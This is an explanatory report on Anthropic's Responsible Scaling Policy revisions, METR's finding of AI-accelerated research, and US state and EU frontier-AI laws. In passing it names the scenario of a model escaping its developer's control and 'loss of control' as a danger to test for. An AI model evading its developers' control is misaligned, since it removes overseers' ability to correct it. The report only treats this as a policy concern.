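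Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When he asked them about what he saw as a broken promise not to push forward the state of the art, he said, they disputed that Anthropic had made one but told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, who he said had been consistent. Outsiders can't check these private conversations, but Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct it. Others complained that people had chosen careers relying on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

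Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who in 2023 had described how company promises could become law, said the old policy had stated clearly when the company would pause. But he agreed that people should now have less faith in the original plan. His case had always depended on governments turning the promises into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. He described version 3.0 as a plan based on transparency instead. Habryka replied that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

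Karnofsky had also come to think that lawmakers are much more likely to require what companies already do than what no company does. If he is right, version 3.0 makes a legal duty to pause less likely, because the first developer to promise a pause no longer offers an example. He thought officials might dismiss the industry recommendations as empty talk, or might conclude that they could not leave safety to the companies, and he considered both views largely true.

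Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They preferred the last option, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also valued the Risk Reports, since no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

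They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic, it would have been a credible signal that the danger was real. A report that admits high risk and defends going ahead would attract less attention. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the added transparency. They also thought that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic was obliged to campaign harder for regulation, and that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals with little downside. Anthropic had also left one existing duty out of the new list of governance commitments. Version 2.2 had required it to notify a US government body when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, much as Anderson-Samways and colleagues had recommended.

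In October 2026, Amodei answered a public critic of the change, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine grounds for doubting Anthropic, which are reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One was that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow or stop. Another was that it had written a separate compliance framework for legal purposes, which Calvin said contained nothing binding on models used inside the company. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, but according to Mowshowitz's summary, he defended these two as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that a race to the top works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier.

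That argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2023 claim that the threat of a pause would drive safety research. If the company must stay at the frontier to have influence, a long pause would defeat its strategy, so competitors have little reason to believe it would carry one out.

Amodei's best evidence of restraint concerned cyberattacks, a risk that no RSP threshold covered. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. Version 2.2 of the RSP had listed cyberattacks only as a subject for continuing assessment, and version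 3.0 dropped them. The delay shows that the company will sometimes give up a large advantage for safety, but it was a management decision and gives lawmakers no rule to copy.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic revised version 3.0 of the policy four times between April and July 2026. It gave the Trust power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and it stated that it might pause even when no commitment required it to. But it also narrowed access to the completely unredacted reports from all regular staff to a group of at least 200 employees.

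The threshold for automated research proved the hardest to define. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, a model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

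In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) had already found that the section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and question framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

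On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers cannot fully check the estimate.

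Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its public share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Meeting the threshold would have had quite different consequences under the policy it had abandoned in February.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least the ASL-4 standard, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers | Ambitious security research and central records of AI development; protection from such attackers is a recommendation to the industry |
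| Argument for safety | Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A Risk Report that assesses the danger and explains whether the benefits justify it |
| Outside review | Yearly check that Anthropic followed its main procedures | The same check, plus published comments from at least one external reviewer if Anthropic significantly redacts a Risk Report covering such a model |
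| Training and release | Neither without adequate safeguards, unless Anthropic used the escape clause | Delay required only in two competitive situations |

In the first of those situations, Anthropic has a clear lead and no competitor is about to build a comparable model. In the second, every competitor at a comparable level can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, but Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

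The old and new thresholds differ. In version 2.2, Anthropic measured acceleration against average progress from 2018 to early 2024, which it put at about 35-fold a year, so doubling that pace meant roughly a thousandfold a year. The November evidence might not have met that test, although a projection would have been enough under either version. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI's abilities as a whole.

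Even so, the timing is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's critics. When the company dropped the pause commitment, Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching abilities like these within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve the required security in that time without a pause, perhaps of years, or restrictions with a similar effect. Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It did delay training and pause releases that November, but version 3.4 left that choice to the company except in the two competitive situations.

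## Which parts governments have made law

Amodei's plan at Bletchley Park relied on governments to make the best parts of company policies binding. Governments could require companies to publish a safety framework, follow it, and accept outside testing or auditing. They could also set their own limits, with the power to stop a release. Requiring a company to follow its framework does little on its own, because the company decides what the framework contains.

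| Measure | Publish a framework | Follow it | Outside testing or audit | State limits and power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Promised | Promised | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | None |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Yearly audit from 2026 | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
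| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not required | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Not required | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yearly audit from 2028 | None |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Sent to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary | Yes | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developers set the limits, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

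### Seoul and SB 1047

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley Park. They promised to publish frameworks by February 2025 defining when a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. Much of the industry had therefore accepted a pause commitment on paper within eight months of Anthropic's first RSP. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that ignored them.

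California's legislature tried to go further that summer with SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It also would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

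In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support California's SB 1047 if lawmakers amended it to remove a proposed state agency for frontier models and a duty on cloud providers to check who was buying large amounts of computing power. The company also wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only if a developer failed to write or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would decide what their plans contained. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

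Anthropic therefore wanted the law to require developers to publish and follow a framework, but it opposed most state control over the framework's contents. Lawmakers made many of the changes it requested, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

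### The state laws

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply and how they protect their model weights. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, such as one involving a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

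A developer must follow its framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes any major change, with a justification, within 30 days. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

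New York's legislature passed a stronger measure, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to remove the ban and model the text on California's law. The final version requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

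Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law adds a check that Anthropic's first RSP put off until ASL-4. But an auditor can only establish whether a company followed its framework, and cannot make the framework stricter. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, characterises all three laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

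### The EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risks. Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires a developer to divide each risk into tiers, mostly according to what a model can do, and to state which tiers it considers acceptable. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail.

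Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce them, for example by withholding or recalling the model. The company must also report its assessment to the EU's AI Office. It must use independent evaluators unless it can find none who are qualified or can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe.

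The Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are legally binding. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

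### The biological-weapon case under both laws

Suppose a company finds that its new model would be operationally useful to someone making a biological weapon, as in Amodei's example. In California, whether the company can legally release the model depends on the company's framework. If the framework forbids release until certain filters work, the company breaks the law by releasing the model before they do. If the framework requires only an assessment and some safeguards, the company can release the model once it has completed the assessment and put the safeguards in place.

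A company that disliked its own rule could also change it first and publish the reason. The test result would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been harmed. Under SB 53, no official can approve or refuse a release, and the fine would be small for a company of this size. For Anthropic, the state would enforce the company's separate compliance framework, not the RSP.

The EU Code comes much closer to the procedure Amodei described. Chemical and biological weapons are among the risks every signatory must assess. A signatory could release a model if it judged that its filters reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 would prohibit both release and further development.

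The company still makes the initial judgement, but the AI Office sees its reasoning and the Commission can overrule the company. This partly answers Mowshowitz's 2023 objection that Anthropic could dismiss its own test results. However, the EU's power is limited to its own market, so a company could keep the model out of the EU and release it elsewhere.

### Form or substance

Karnofsky said in February 2026 that much of the most promising regulation that governments had passed or nearly passed was a requirement to have something like an RSP. But he did not think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under certain conditions.

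A commenter replied that Measure 4.2 does this, and that the Code decides whether a risk is acceptable in essentially the same way as an RSP. The commenter also said that every major developer had agreed to the Code, which was not quite right because Meta had refused to sign it. The commenter then pointed out that SB 53 and RAISE oblige companies to follow their frameworks, and asked how these laws differed from the kind that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments.

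California's law left Anthropic free to choose its commitments. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when the company replaced its pause commitment with version 3.0 of its policy, and nothing in the law prevented this. Karnofsky's description therefore fits the American laws well, but it is too pessimistic about Europe, where Anthropic signed the Code and remains subject to Measure 4.2 regardless of what it promises in its own policy.

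But the Code doesn't state what probability of disaster society will accept, an omission Simeon Campos also found in the RSP in 2023. Each developer proposes its own limit. The European rule's force will depend on whether the Commission rejects limits that are too generous, and the Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for only a few months.

It is harder to establish that company policies caused these laws. The best direct evidence is in the findings of SB 53, where California's legislature noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. This is close to the process Christiano predicted, in which lawmakers would cite existing practice to justify a rule. Anthropic also lobbied for the laws, and Amodei credits the company in *Policy on the AI Exponential* with helping to pass SB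 53, RAISE and SB 315.

The record also supports Akash Wasil's fear that governments would settle for too little. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE both included a ban on dangerous releases. Neither ban became law, but the duty to publish a framework did. The companies' example may have made disclosure easier to enact without helping the stricter rules. This sequence does not show whether lawmakers would have done more or less if no company had published a policy.

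### What Anthropic asked for

Over time, Anthropic asked governments for stronger measures while weakening its promises about its own conduct. In October 2024, a month after Newsom's veto, Anthropic repeated in *The case for targeted regulation* that RSPs were a prototype for regulation and urged governments to act within eighteen months. It wanted governments to require developers to publish RSP-like policies and test results, with some way to verify their accuracy. It recognised that a company could meet such a rule by publishing very weak safeguards, so it also wanted incentives for better ones. It suggested that regulators could specify the dangers each policy had to address or set standards for the policies, but did not choose between these options. It did not ask for a power to stop a release.

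Amodei later explained this caution by writing that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would provide the evidence for a better law later. This is a coherent reason to begin with transparency, but doing so meant that Anthropic spent those years asking for less than the testing and auditing regime Amodei had described at Bletchley Park.

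In June 2026 Amodei decided that transparency was no longer enough. He compared AI models to aircraft, which companies must test and regulators can ground. He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. Under his proposal, the government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing mandatory.

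The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. With this proposal, Anthropic had asked for all four things a government could take from the prototype.

Four months later, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described it as a translation of the June proposal into legislative language. But the bill was weaker than that proposal in several respects. In the table below, "preemption" means a federal law overrides state laws. The final column covers the principles Amodei published on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

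| | June proposal | Draft bill, leaked in October | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | A qualified evaluator publishes a review of the company's tests and risk reports | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves | Testing and auditing, plus evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's |
| Stopping a model | Government can block or deter deployment at a significant risk of catastrophe | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent | Limits on the speed at which AI improves AI, and delay of releases on safety grounds |
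| Preemption | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal | Overrides SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Federal law is mainly a minimum, and states can go further in most areas |

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill for Congress used the same threshold of harm as California's SB 53 (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). SB 53 uses those figures to determine which dangers a company must plan for, while the draft used them to limit when the government could intervene. To intervene over a biological weapon, officials would have had to prove an imminent risk before anyone had used the model to make one.

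*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, but only the FRONTIER Act set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expected evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that a court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. He thought the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim did consider the draft's rules on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

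Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that the company would revise the language on preemption. Mowshowitz was not persuaded, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it is prepared to accept. This matters for the prototype argument because lawmakers may treat a safety-minded company's draft as the strictest rule worth considering, rather than as the minimum Karnofsky had hoped for.

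### Voluntary steps and the prospects in Congress

Amodei corrected much of this in the November essay, where he proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Complying with the law would not protect them from lawsuits over harm caused by carelessness.

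As in 2023, he paired his advice to governments with things Anthropic was already doing, which he called first steps towards the proposed framework:

- Anthropic delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the models do what their developers intend).
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve later ones.
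- It paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers against misuse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If a company trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of each cycle, although researchers could keep using the previous model during it. He described the wait as an experiment and said it might be lengthened.

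These steps slow Anthropic down and give lawmakers working examples of a delay. They differ from the original if-then commitments because no test result triggered them and no published condition determines when the training delay must end. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei still considered a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

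In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about preemption and lawsuits but considered even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He thought that by trying to lead on both safety and capability, the company encouraged others to race towards superintelligence. After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reported that some lawmakers wanted to go further than Amodei and called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

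Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026. Lotz expected the coming shift in the balance of power in Washington to matter, and reported growing calls for restrictions on AI development. State lawmakers were also considering stronger rules. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, a Massachusetts Senate proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, and Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI about it.

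Amodei expected the next few months to be busy for legislation and promised to take part personally. In a post translated in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic should not have presented its October draft as a complete bill and that the preemption clause was too broad. He said the company would support state and federal bills that matched his five principles and try to amend those that did not.
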